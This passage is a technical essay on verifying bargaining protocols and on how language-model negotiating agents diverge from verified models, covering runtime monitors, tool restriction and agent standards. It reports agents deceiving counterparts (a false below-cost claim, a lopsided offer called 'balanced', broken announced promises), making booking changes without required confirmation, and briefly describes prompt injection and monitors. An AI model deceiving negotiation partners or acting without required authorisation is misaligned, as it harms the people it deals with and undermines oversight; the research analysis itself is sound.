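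- By the same reasoning, a seller's expected profit is at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
- Together they need an average of 1/3, but the average gain from trade is only 1/6.

An outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6 per negotiation.

Without a subsidy, the parties can miss trades that would benefit both. Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* analyses a sealed-offer auction. In its split-the-difference version, the parties trade if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, at the price halfway between them. If the item is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, then in one equilibrium the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. For example, if v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the buyer offers about 0.48, the seller asks for about 0.52, and they miss a trade worth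 0.2.

For values between 0 and 1, the difference d = v − c has density 1 − d. The average gain in this equilibrium is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 27/192. The same integral from 0 to 1 is 32/192, the average gain if all worthwhile trades took place. The auction thus captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%, even though it misses 7 out of 16 worthwhile trades, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones.

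Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules do better on average with these values. But the auction also has much worse equilibria. If the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks for 1, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing only its own price.

Designers usually accept some lost trades. In the price protocol, the requirement "if v > c, then F deal" becomes "if v − c ≥ 1/4, then F deal", and the claim must also assume that the parties play the first equilibrium. A fixed price of 1/2 avoids that assumption, because each party can accept if the price suits it, whatever the other does. It captures 3/4 of the gains from trade in the uniform example. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that, for many other distributions, a fixed price loses at most half of the gains, provided that the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

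Changing the situation can also help. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) show in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that losses in some trading mechanisms shrink as more traders join. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that a party's profit is value minus price, and find that two parties can then sometimes make every worthwhile trade.

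### Why can't a model checker prove these results?

A model checker examines one finite model at a time. If the network in the model can lose messages, the checker can find a run on which a particular protocol fails, but the two generals result applies to every possible protocol. Refuting many protocols doesn't prove that none can work. At ASML, model checking had refuted every symmetric design that was tried, but an attempt to prove the task impossible then revealed one that works.

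A program could in principle check all protocols up to a certain size. Suppose each party has three internal states and can send two kinds of message. In each state, it may receive either message or nothing, so it can face nine situations. In each situation, it chooses one of three next states and sends either message or nothing, so it has nine possible responses. This gives 9^9, or about 387 million, possible programs for each party and about 1.5 × 10^17 pairs. Even if all of them failed, a protocol with four states might still work. The proofs avoid this problem because they apply to protocols of any size.

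For private values, a finite model can even give the opposite answer. Suppose the item is worth 0 or 60 to the seller and 30 or 90 to the buyer, with equal probability. Both report their values, and the rules set these prices:

| Seller reports | Buyer reports | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 27 |
| 0 | 90 | 45 |
| 60 | 90 | 63 |
| 60 | 30 | no trade |

A buyer with value 90 earns 36 on average by telling the truth and only 31.5 by reporting 30. No other lie is profitable either, so honesty is an equilibrium and every worthwhile trade takes place without a subsidy. A model checker would correctly confirm this. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply, because the values no longer come from a continuous range. A modeller who rounds values this coarsely could easily conclude that the real negotiation loses no trades.

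Rounding can also make a protocol look worse than it is. In the PRISM study of contract signing with a judge, the highest risk to the honest party under the original protocol, with a first probability of 0.001, came out as 0.1 when the judge drew from ten numbers and 0.001 when the judge drew from a thousand.

The impossibility results are still useful for testing a model. Suppose the modeled network can lose any message, and neither party records a deal before hearing from the other. If the protocol passes the checks for termination, outcome consistency and EF deal, the model contains a mistake or a hidden assumption, such as a limit on consecutive lost messages.

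## Does a deployed agent behave like the agent in the model?

Model checking proves properties of a model. A company that wants to rely on the result has to assume that its buying program, the seller's program and the network between them all match that model. This involves five assumptions, and the table shows one way each can fail, using versions of the price protocol from earlier sections.

| Assumption | A failure | Requirement at risk |
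|---|---|---|
| The code matches the model. | The buyer's program records a deal when it sends its acceptance, although in the model it waits for the confirmation. | Outcome consistency |
| Every message maps to exactly one protocol move. | The seller writes "60 might work", and the buyer's program treats this as an offer and accepts it. | A deal only at a price someone offered |
| Queues and clocks behave as modelled. | The buyer takes a minute to accept instead of 20 seconds, and the seller has already timed out. | Outcome consistency |
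| The agent makes only legal moves, and eventually moves. | The buyer reads a binding offer and never replies. | Termination |
| The price it accepts serves its owner. | The buyer can pay at most 50 and accepts 55. | No deal beyond a reservation price |

A hand-written agent computes a price from a formula and sends it in a fixed format, so its builders can check most of this by reading the code. An agent built on a language model composes its own messages, and nobody can list in advance what it might write. (The first assumption concerns ordinary software, and ordinary slips can break it. The printed listing of ASML's protocol, for example, puts a party's confirmation into the wrong queue.)

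### Turning words into moves

The most detailed field evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, agents built on Claude used an office messaging channel to trade the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent had $100 to spend and made deals without human approval. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

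The agents wrote in free text, without a fixed protocol, but some of their exchanges still fit the price protocol. For a folding bike, the seller asked for $75, the buyer offered $55, the seller came down to $65 and the buyer accepted. Other exchanges are harder to fit. One buyer's agent asked whether the $10 price of a painting was flexible, and the seller's agent replied, "If you're ready to shake on it, this spooky fella is yours!" As printed, the reply could be a refusal to go below $10 or an agreement to take less. This ambiguity is a problem for a program, which has to record a price, though two colleagues can resolve it when they meet.

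Albayaydh and Zhao ran into this problem when they let agents bargain in unstructured dialogue. Their program missed some genuine agreements, as might happen if an agent agrees in a full sentence but leaves out the keyword the program looks for. After they corrected for this, one model's success rate was about 97%, much closer to the other model's 93.3% than it had first seemed. The mistake affected only the statistics in this case, but if two companies each used their own program to read the messages, one program could record a deal that the other missed.

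The mistake is avoidable, at least in a controlled setting. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), 159 of 162 negotiations ended in a contract, and the program read every contract correctly, according to a manual check.

### Slow answers

Language models vary widely in how long they take to answer. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed three models working on the same problems in rounds. On school arithmetic, the fastest took 1.3 seconds per round and the slowest 15.2. On competition mathematics, the times ranged from 5.8 to 370.6 seconds. The slowest model changed from round to round, so leaving one model out wouldn't have solved the problem of delays.

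Replying to an offer probably takes less thought than solving a competition problem, but a timeout has to allow for the slowest reply. The price protocol with a timeout was safe only if the buyer answered within 20 seconds. If the buyer's language model takes a minute to reply, its acceptance can again cross the seller's withdrawal. The buyer's program could quit after 20 seconds if the model hasn't replied, but it would then lose deals that the model was about to accept.

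Experiments with language-model agents rarely test this assumption, because the agents usually take turns or move in synchronised rounds. Even in Project Deal, software called on the agents in random order.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents can agree on a number when no agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one of these starting numbers. In every round, each agent sends its current number and a short justification to all the others, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is a valid consensus if all the agents then have the same number and it is one of the starting numbers.

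A few lines of ordinary code would solve this immediately by having every agent announce a number and then switch to the lowest. The language models did much worse, even when no agents were hostile.

| Runs | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All 600 | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible hostile agents | 59.1% |
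| Qwen3-14B, prompt doesn't mention them | 75.4% |

Most of the failures were timeouts, so termination failed more often than validity. The agents often kept sending messages until the simulator cut them off, but they seldom stopped with a wrong result. As with the contract net, fair scheduling wouldn't have prevented the timeouts.

The percentages don't show how current agents behave, because they come from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, small open models far less capable than those available in late 2026.

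The closest test on a newer model is by Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*. It also gives the agents something to disagree about. A network of 36 agents has 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half of the agents earn £0.20 if everyone chooses red and £0.15 if everyone chooses blue, and for the other half it is the reverse. Without unanimity, nobody earns anything. Each agent sees only its neighbours' choices. ChatGPT 5.6-sol succeeded in 129 of 180 games, but the result depended heavily on the network:

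| Network | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Local groups with random shortcuts | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Nine groups of four, each linked to the next | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Six older open models succeeded in 165 of 2,160 games. Most successes came in an easier version, where an agent could message the whole network. In the six versions that ChatGPT also played, the older models succeeded in 2 of 1,080 games.

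A capable model can still get stuck in the groups of four. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours has no reason to switch when its own group is entirely red, even if the next group is entirely blue. Every agent keeps making legal moves, although all of them would earn more by agreeing on a colour. Messages help because agents can describe what is outside their own group.

Some newer models also have trouble reaching agreement when several parties negotiate. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), simulated negotiations ended without agreement in all 135 runs where the models used their built-in reasoning. With an added ledger, 141 of 180 runs reached a negotiated ending. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that filters taken from classical consensus algorithms can also restore agreement.

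### Two parties and a price

Pairs of agents bargaining over a price get stuck much less often. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each against a scripted opponent. When a mutually acceptable price existed, twelve of the models reached a deal at least 95% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, reached one 52% of the time.

The models also mostly kept to the rules. Zhang and colleagues counted negotiations in which an agent took an invalid action, named a price outside the allowed range or went beyond its own reservation price. Seven models never did any of these, and the worst did so in 2.06% of its negotiations. But a proof that assumes legal moves assumes there are no violations at all, and finding none in 1,800 negotiations is still compatible with a true rate of one in 600 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval),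 which would mean about 1,700 violations in a million negotiations.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a setup very close to the price protocol. A buyer and a seller alternated for two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. Every negotiation therefore ended, as the verified turn limit guarantees. A profitable price always existed, but the parties didn't always find one. With six messages, Grok 4.7 reached a deal in 80% of negotiations when each side knew only that such a price existed, and in all of them when each side knew the other's valuation.

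### Agreements that dissolve

In the price protocol, a deal is permanent, so the protocol satisfies G (deal → G deal), which means "once there is a deal, there always is one". Classical consensus protocols similarly guarantee that once a majority of the machines has accepted a value, that value does not change.

Ruan and colleagues argue that a majority among reasoning agents is different, because the agents may change their answers after reading each other's arguments. In their example, three agents answer a mathematical question with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, the first agent finds its mistake and switches to 13, which becomes the majority answer. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

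How often an agent changes its answer after seeing another agent's depends on the model. Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of its 100 answers to quiz questions and 70 of its 90 answers to competition problems after seeing answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. After seeing Llama's answers, DeepSeek-R1 changed only 1 of its quiz answers and 10 of its competition answers.

Ruan and colleagues' protocol waits until enough agents have given the same answer for several rounds in a row. This filters out brief coincidences, but two stable rounds don't guarantee a third. They also prove that the answers never get worse, assuming that an agent who sees several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Their results on 90 competition problems contradict this assumption, though they consider their experiments strong support for it. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of the problems, and Llama, after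 seeing its solutions, solved 54.4%, so Llama saw a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer on at least 14 problems. The assumption also has no clear equivalent in bargaining, where a higher price is better for the seller and worse for the buyer.

The danger in a negotiation is treating what the agents currently say as the result. Suppose three firms bargain in a group chat and each writes that a price of 60 is fine. If their programs record nothing, one firm may reopen the price when the discussion turns to delivery dates.

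An agent's promise to hold a price until Friday is no substitute for a recorded deal, because it doesn't make the offer binding in the sense that the repaired price protocol requires. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a publicly announced action in a one-shot game and then let them choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers assigned the announcements and set no penalty for breaking them, so the rate may differ for promises that agents make themselves.

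### Legal moves and bad deals

An agent can follow every rule of the protocol and still harm its owner. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, the buyer, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, chose to accept a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it. In its private explanation, it calculated that it would lose 13.6 and said it should reject the offer. Across 270 negotiations between Sonnet agents, an agent tried to accept a loss-making price 13 times, and in 11 of these it wrote in its explanation that it should reject the price. A safeguard outside the model blocked all 13 attempts. Perhaps the model chose its action before it had finished the calculation, since the experiment ran all the models with low reasoning effort.

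Losses are harder to spot in contracts with several clauses. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents accepted deals that left them worse off 15.1% of the time.

Checking the price against the owner's limit catches only outright losses. In two of Project Deal's parallel markets, where the deals didn't count, Anthropic randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. On average, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The participants didn't notice, and rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

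A deal can also come too late. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), 4,080 supply-chain negotiations took 12,490 rounds, or about three each. If each round of delay reduced a deal's value by 10%, a deal reached in the third round would be worth 19% less than one reached in the first.

The owner's limit may itself be wrong. In a model, the reservation price is a given number, but Anthropic's agents had to infer their owners' wishes from an interview of less than ten minutes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, a purchase that could satisfy every requirement discussed so far.

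Project Deal was a pilot among colleagues, in a market that Anthropic hadn't made especially competitive. Agents that represent rival companies will face stronger incentives to exploit each other. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic describes an increase in real-world interactions between agents as imminent.

### What is a legal-move assumption worth if the seller can talk?

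For some requirements, the verification result still holds when a deployed agent uses a different strategy from the agent in the model. Termination and outcome consistency in the price protocol hold for every pair of strategies, including those in which the buyer gives in to a persuasive seller.

The reservation-price requirement is more vulnerable. Model checking showed that the buyer has a strategy that never exceeds its limit, but a seller who can write freely may talk the buyer out of following it. Even within the limit, wording can cost an agent money. Zhang and colleagues' simulator fixed each price before a language model wrote the accompanying message, so the wording never changed the offer. In some negotiations the wording reflected the opponent's attitude, which should have helped the agents. All 13 models did worse in these negotiations, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available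 gain, and the difference was statistically clear for nine. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall result, was among those that lost the most. Zhang and colleagues found that friendly wording led agents to concede too much.

Tone also affects whether the two sides reach a deal. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), buyers told to be angry got steep concessions from sellers but almost never closed a deal. Happy buyers closed more deals but paid more than fearful ones.

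Rules that cover only offers, acceptances and withdrawals also allow false statements. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, an item cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The buyer offered 25. The seller replied that this was below its cost, although its private notes recorded a profit of 2.6 at that price. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26, which the seller also refused, although both would have gained. As Erdogan and colleagues point out, one conversation can't show that the false claim changed the outcome. Sometimes the other side objects to a misleading claim. When one GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%, its opponent protested and got a more even split.

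Free text also lets an agent reveal its reservation price, which the price protocol has no move for. In Project Deal, the agent that wanted a bike advertised that it had up to $100 to spend. The other side can use such information to get a better price. When both sides knew each other's valuations and had six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers that moved first took 98.7% of the gain.

Anthropic also warns of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text cause an agent to take unwanted actions. If the agent can only offer, accept or quit, a malicious message can lead at worst to a bad deal or no deal. But if it can also send emails and make payments, the message may persuade it to pay outside the protocol, which the verification doesn't cover.

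## How can a deployed agent be held to a verified protocol?

One way to hold a deployed agent to a verified protocol is to send every message through a runtime monitor, a program that watches a live negotiation and reports or blocks messages that break a rule. If the monitor blocks them, only legal moves reach the seller, whatever the buyer's language model writes. This works only if the agent has no other channel to the seller and can't make payments on its own.

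### A monitor for the price protocol

For the price protocol with 100 prices and 20 turns, the monitor can be very short:

```
start:  status = open, turn = 1, mover = buyer, last = none

when party x sends a message:
  if status is not open, or x is not the mover: reject
  offer p:   if turn < 20 and p is from 1 to 100:
               last = p, turn = turn + 1, switch mover, forward
  accept p:  if p = last:
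               status = deal at p, forward
  quit:      status = no deal, forward
  in all other cases: reject
```

Suppose the seller offers 65 and adds a note that "60 might work". The buyer's program treats the note as an offer and sends "accept 60". The monitor has recorded no offer of 60, so it rejects the acceptance, and the buyer can still accept 65, make a counter-offer or quit. The monitor also stops a party from accepting its own offer, because the turn passes to the other party as soon as the offer is sent.

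State explosion hardly affects a monitor, because the monitor follows a single run and stores one state at a time. The version of the protocol that bans repeated offers has about 3 × 10^21 open states, but its monitor only has to store a list of at most 19 past offers.

A shared monitor could enforce reservation prices only if both parties revealed their limits to whoever runs it. It is safer for each company to run a second, private monitor that blocks any offer or acceptance from its own agent that violates the company's limit.

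### What blocking can't do

A monitor that can only block messages or stop the negotiation enforces safety properties. It can't enforce "the negotiation eventually ends", because no finite part of a run violates that requirement, so the monitor never detects a violation. If the buyer has gone silent, the monitor also has no message to block.

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) traces this limit to Fred Schneider, who introduced monitors that halt a program when it is about to break a rule. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) compares these monitors with more powerful ones. The last column applies the comparison to bargaining.

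| The monitor can | It can enforce | In the price protocol |
|---|---|---|
| stop the run | safety properties | It ends the talks at the first illegal message. |
| suppress single actions | safety properties, without ending the run | It drops the illegal message and lets the party try again. |
| insert actions | some liveness properties too | It quits on behalf of a silent party. |

A deadline makes termination enforceable because "the negotiation ends within 20 turns" is a safety property. The test `turn < 20` enforces part of it by rejecting an offer on the last turn. The monitor also needs a clock in case an agent goes silent. If the mover makes no legal move within, say, 30 seconds, the monitor closes the negotiation, records "no deal" and notifies both parties. Illegal messages don't reset the clock, so an agent can't stall the negotiation by repeating an illegal acceptance.

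Earlier, a timeout while the buyer's acceptance was in transit left the parties with different records. Here, such a timeout does no harm if both parties treat the monitor's record as the result. An acceptance then counts only if it reaches the monitor in time, and the buyer records a deal only when the monitor confirms it. Like the observer in the protocols of Bocchi and colleagues, the monitor alone settles the choice. If it crashes, though, both parties have to wait, and if the network loses its notice, one of them may never learn the result.

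Letting a monitor insert moves in a negotiation is risky. It could guarantee a deal by accepting on the buyer's behalf, but no buyer would want that. Withdrawing on the buyer's behalf is less drastic, but the buyer can still lose a good deal.

Researchers have built such monitors for agents based on language models. *VIGIL* (2026) applies Schneider's limit to them and uses an automatic solver to check at each decision whether the recorded events satisfy the rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) constrains the text earlier, while the language model is generating it. Its agents followed the rules in 100% of cases on several benchmarks.

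### Taking illegal moves off the menu

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that restricts which actions an agent can choose. Language models act through tools, which are functions they can call, and on each turn the library offers only the tools that are legal in the current state. In the price protocol, a buyer on turn 1 would get "offer" and "quit" but not "accept". The library also checks the protocol when a programmer defines it, and rejects it if some state has no path to a final state. A protocol that passes this check satisfies the weaker version of termination, AG EF end.

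Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the simulated customers told it to "just do it and stop asking".

| Language model | Runs with an unconfirmed change, rule only in the prompt | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
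| GPT-4.1 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

As Sikaroudi points out, the zeros are true by construction because the library and the measurement use the same test for a "yes". That test looks for a keyword, so "yes, but not that one" would count as permission. The library guarantees that the agent makes only legal moves, but another program has to decide which move a sentence represents.

With Haiku, the restricted agent completed 105 of 128 tasks and the ordinary agent 112, a difference that could be due to chance. In most of the runs where only the ordinary agent succeeded, the restricted one had given up and transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark's score missed many of the violations. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change received full scores because the final booking was as expected. A bargaining test that checks only the final price would miss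 violations in the same way.

### What agent standards fix

Agents from different companies need a common message format before anyone can monitor them. Google created the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to provide one, and Axios reported in August that the standard was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). According to the foundation, A2A standardises the task, the message, the artifact that the task produces, and a card that describes an agent and how to reach it. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a task can end as completed, cancelled, failed or rejected, or it can pause until the other side supplies more input or authorisation.

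The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol doesn't set bargaining rules. An offer of 60 is only text or data inside a message, and the standard doesn't specify whose turn it is, which offer an acceptance refers to or whether an offer is binding. The task states don't reliably show the outcome either, because if talks end without a deal, one company might mark the task as completed and another as rejected. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but the term there refers to agreeing on whether to exchange text, files or structured data. FIPA, an older standards body for software agents, went further and defined whole interaction protocols, including the contract net, according to *FASTRIC* (2025).

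*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can add such rules as an extension, which an agent declares in its card. One existing extension, AP2, covers payments and assigns each agent at least one role. Albayaydh and Zhao propose another for alternating offers. In their format, every offer includes a turn number and a deadline, and every acceptance refers to a specific offer.

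Their printed rules show why such an extension needs checking before anyone enforces it:

- An offer states the share of each issue that its sender wants. One rule requires the two parties' latest shares to add up to at most 1. Read literally, this bans disagreement: if the seller asks for 70%, the buyer can't ask for more than 30%, which the seller has already offered.
- Another rule demands a stated reason when a party makes an offer that is worse for itself two turns in a row. A party that concedes steadily does exactly this.
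- No rule requires an acceptance to refer to the other party's offer, or to the latest one.

The software may have followed more sensible rules, but a monitor that enforced the printed ones would block ordinary bargaining. A model checker would find the first problem immediately if the modeller asked whether a party can ever demand more than the other has offered.

### Thirty formulas and no model checker

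Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, wrote 30 temporal-logic properties for systems that combine A2A with MCP, a standard for connecting language models to tools. Sixteen of them are about a host agent, which splits a user's request into sub-tasks and gives them to other agents or tools. The other 14 are about the life of a single sub-task. Here are four of the 30 (AX means "in every next state"):

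1. Every request eventually gets a response: AG (request → AF response).
2. A sub-task starts only when all the sub-tasks it depends on are complete.
3. The user gets a response only after every sub-task has started.
4. A sub-task that enters the error state stays there: AG (error → AX error).

Allegrini and colleagues didn't run a model checker on these properties. They leave deriving models from code and checking them to future work.

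A check might have exposed a conflict among these four properties. Suppose a user asks for a bicycle, and the host agent plans to agree on a price and then pay. If the negotiation ends in the error state, it never completes, so the payment never starts. Under the third property, the user then gets no response, which violates the first. All four properties can hold only if sub-tasks never fail permanently, or if the host agent replaces the plan when one does.

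Another property requires every call to an outside agent to get a response eventually. When that agent belongs to a rival company, this is an assumption about the rival, and the company making the call can't enforce it without a timeout.

Later work did model check A2A, though not for bargaining. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, translated the text of five agent standards into models. Their A2A model has four agents, three capabilities and eight messages, and they explored runs of up to 12 operations. Four of the six security requirements failed. In one counterexample, an agent passes on a broader permission than it received. The A2A specification doesn't forbid this, so Zheng and colleagues class it as a design gap rather than a breach of the standard. Another proposed message standard, *μACP* (2026), has also been model checked,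 but without the content of the messages.

### Free chat, fixed messages and a monitor

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether a monitor improves what agents agree on, using two small Llama models that are both far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second valued A at 1 and B at 2. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, an efficiency of 0.75.

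The agents negotiated in free chat, in structured messages, or in structured messages that passed through a monitor. If a message broke a firm rule, the monitor returned it to its sender. It flagged suspicious messages but let them through. Each combination of model and condition had 30 trials. The efficiency figures cover only the trials the program counted as deals.

| Model | Condition | Deals | Mean efficiency | Standard deviation |
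|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free chat | 27 of 30 (29 after correction) | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| | structured | 30 of 30 | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| | structured, monitor | 30 of 30 | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | free chat | 28 of 30 | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| | structured | 30 of 30 | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| | structured, monitor | 30 of 30 | 0.828 | 0.058 |

Albayaydh and Zhao consider the narrower spread with the monitor their most robust finding because it appears in both models, but the evidence is good only for the smaller model. If the results are roughly normally distributed, that model's drop from 0.152 to 0.083 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A change as large as the larger model's, from 0.066 to 0.058, would turn up about half the time even if the monitor did nothing. Albayaydh and Zhao also planned to count how often the monitor intervened but give no figures, so it isn't clear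 what narrowed the spread.

The monitor's effect on the mean was within the range of chance for both models, which isn't surprising, since an even split breaks no rule. Structured messages seemed to help Llama 4 Scout find better divisions, with a gain of 0.074 that is unlikely to be due to chance.

One of the failures in free chat came from real confusion, when an agent made a counter-offer and then wrote "ACCEPT" after it, accepting its own proposal. The structured format makes this harder because each message has a single type. If the agent sent the acceptance in a separate message, the monitor for the price protocol would reject it.

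The second experiment was an auction in which three agents with different values for an item each made one sealed bid. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Truthful bidding is optimal under this rule because a bid affects only whether the bidder wins, not what it pays. All the trials used structured messages and the monitor. In all 30 trials with each model, the item went to the agent that valued it most, at 90. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

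These deviations probably cost the winner nothing, since the next-highest value was 65. But if a rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won the item at a loss. The monitor couldn't have caught these deviations because no message contains a bidder's true value. It can verify that a bidder reveals the bid it committed to.

The third experiment failed. Three agents, each knowing only its own costs, had six rounds to agree unanimously on an identical list of who would do which of five jobs. Only 1 of 24 trials succeeded, with an efficiency of 52.2%, and then the researchers ran out of their daily quota of model calls. The planned comparison wouldn't have worked anyway, because a programming gap gave the agents the same strict instructions in all three conditions. There are no transcripts, so nobody can tell whether the agents broke the format or followed it and still disagreed.

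### Filtering what the agents read

A monitor checks what an agent sends, but a wrapper can also change what the agent receives. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* uses such a wrapper in a number-agreement game like that of Berdoz and colleagues, with 15 honest agents and a varying number of hostile ones, all built on a small Llama model. With *f* hostile agents, the wrapper removes the *f* lowest and *f* highest numbers and passes the rest to an honest agent's language model.

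| Hostile agents | No filter | Filter removes the true number from each end | Filter removes 6 from each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60–70% | no effect | 100% |
| 2 | 10–30% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 20–30% | 100% | 100% |

The table gives the share of trials in which all the honest agents ended with the same number. Each figure comes from only ten trials, except that ranges in the no-filter column cover two sets of trials. The filter still helped when there were no hostile agents, presumably because it narrowed the range of numbers the agents reacted to. On a densely connected network in which agents heard only from their neighbours, agreement was already common without the filter, so adding it made little difference.

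Classical theory guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of the agents are hostile, yet the filter also worked beyond this limit. The hostile agents' proposals were easy to remove because they were near 0 or 50. These agents didn't know about the filter, and an opponent that did could choose numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals.

The honest agents also had no preference about the result. In a price negotiation, the lowest and highest numbers are usually the buyer's and seller's real positions. The filter would discard both, leaving nothing if there were only two parties. Such a filter might help several agents on the same side agree on a joint bid before they negotiate with the seller.

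### Generating the code

A company can also avoid writing the protocol software by hand. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) generate each agent's program from a single description of the whole exchange. Every choice and loop has an owner, and when the owner decides, the generated code sends the other parties the information they need to follow. Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs can't deadlock, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

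In the price protocol, only the buyer would be able to choose on odd turns, and only the seller on even ones. The seller could not quit while the buyer was deciding, so an acceptance and a withdrawal could not cross in transit. This has the same effect and drawback as binding offers.

Language models appear in these programs as functions whose answers can be anything of the right type. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how well they bargain, but it doesn't guarantee termination, because the party that controls a loop can keep it going forever. The method also requires both parties to run the generated code. A rival will probably run its own code, and in that case the company needs a monitor or a way to test the rival's program.

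### Replaying counterexamples

Conformance testing compares a finished program with the model. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) turn each counterexample from the model checker into a series of calls to the real software and test the requirement after every step. If the failure reappears, the fault is real. Otherwise, the model may be wrong, or another part of the software may prevent the problem. In the later study by Zheng and colleagues, nine of ten findings about MCP and A2A reappeared in the real software. The tenth didn't, because the web layer underneath MCP made up for the weakness in the model.

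One good test for the price protocol is to make an acceptance and a withdrawal cross. The tester holds back the buyer's acceptance until the seller's program has quit, then delivers both messages and compares the two records. A tester can also try every move in the model, because with a single price and 20 turns the basic version has 22 states and only 58 moves, not counting the loops on final states. A program that passes could still mishandle a particular price, such as 100. The Agentic AI Foundation says A2A has its own testing kit, but a kit for the standard can't test bargaining rules that the standard doesn't contain.

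### How many trials are enough?

Ordinary software usually gives the same response when a tester repeats a test, but a language model may pass the first time and fail the second. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes safety for such agents as "a matter of probability". The tester therefore has to run repeated trials and decide how many to run.

To estimate how often something happens to within an error ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to run

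n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent trials. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality and holds whatever the true rate is. If a tester only wants to show that violations are rarer than some rate r, and sees none, the chance of such luck at rate r is (1 − r)^n. The tester needs enough trials to push this below δ. With δ = 5%, the numbers are:

| Goal | Trials |
|---|---|
| Deal rate to within 10 percentage points | 185 |
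| Deal rate to within 5 points | 738 |
| Deal rate to within 1 point | 18,445 |
| Violations below 1 in 10, none seen | 29 |
| Violations below 1 in 1,000, none seen | 2,995 |
| Violations below 1 in a million, none seen | about 3 million |

Albayaydh and Zhao report 30 deals in 30 trials, and this result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. But the number of trials needed doesn't depend on the number of states, so this method also works for negotiations that are far too large for a model checker.

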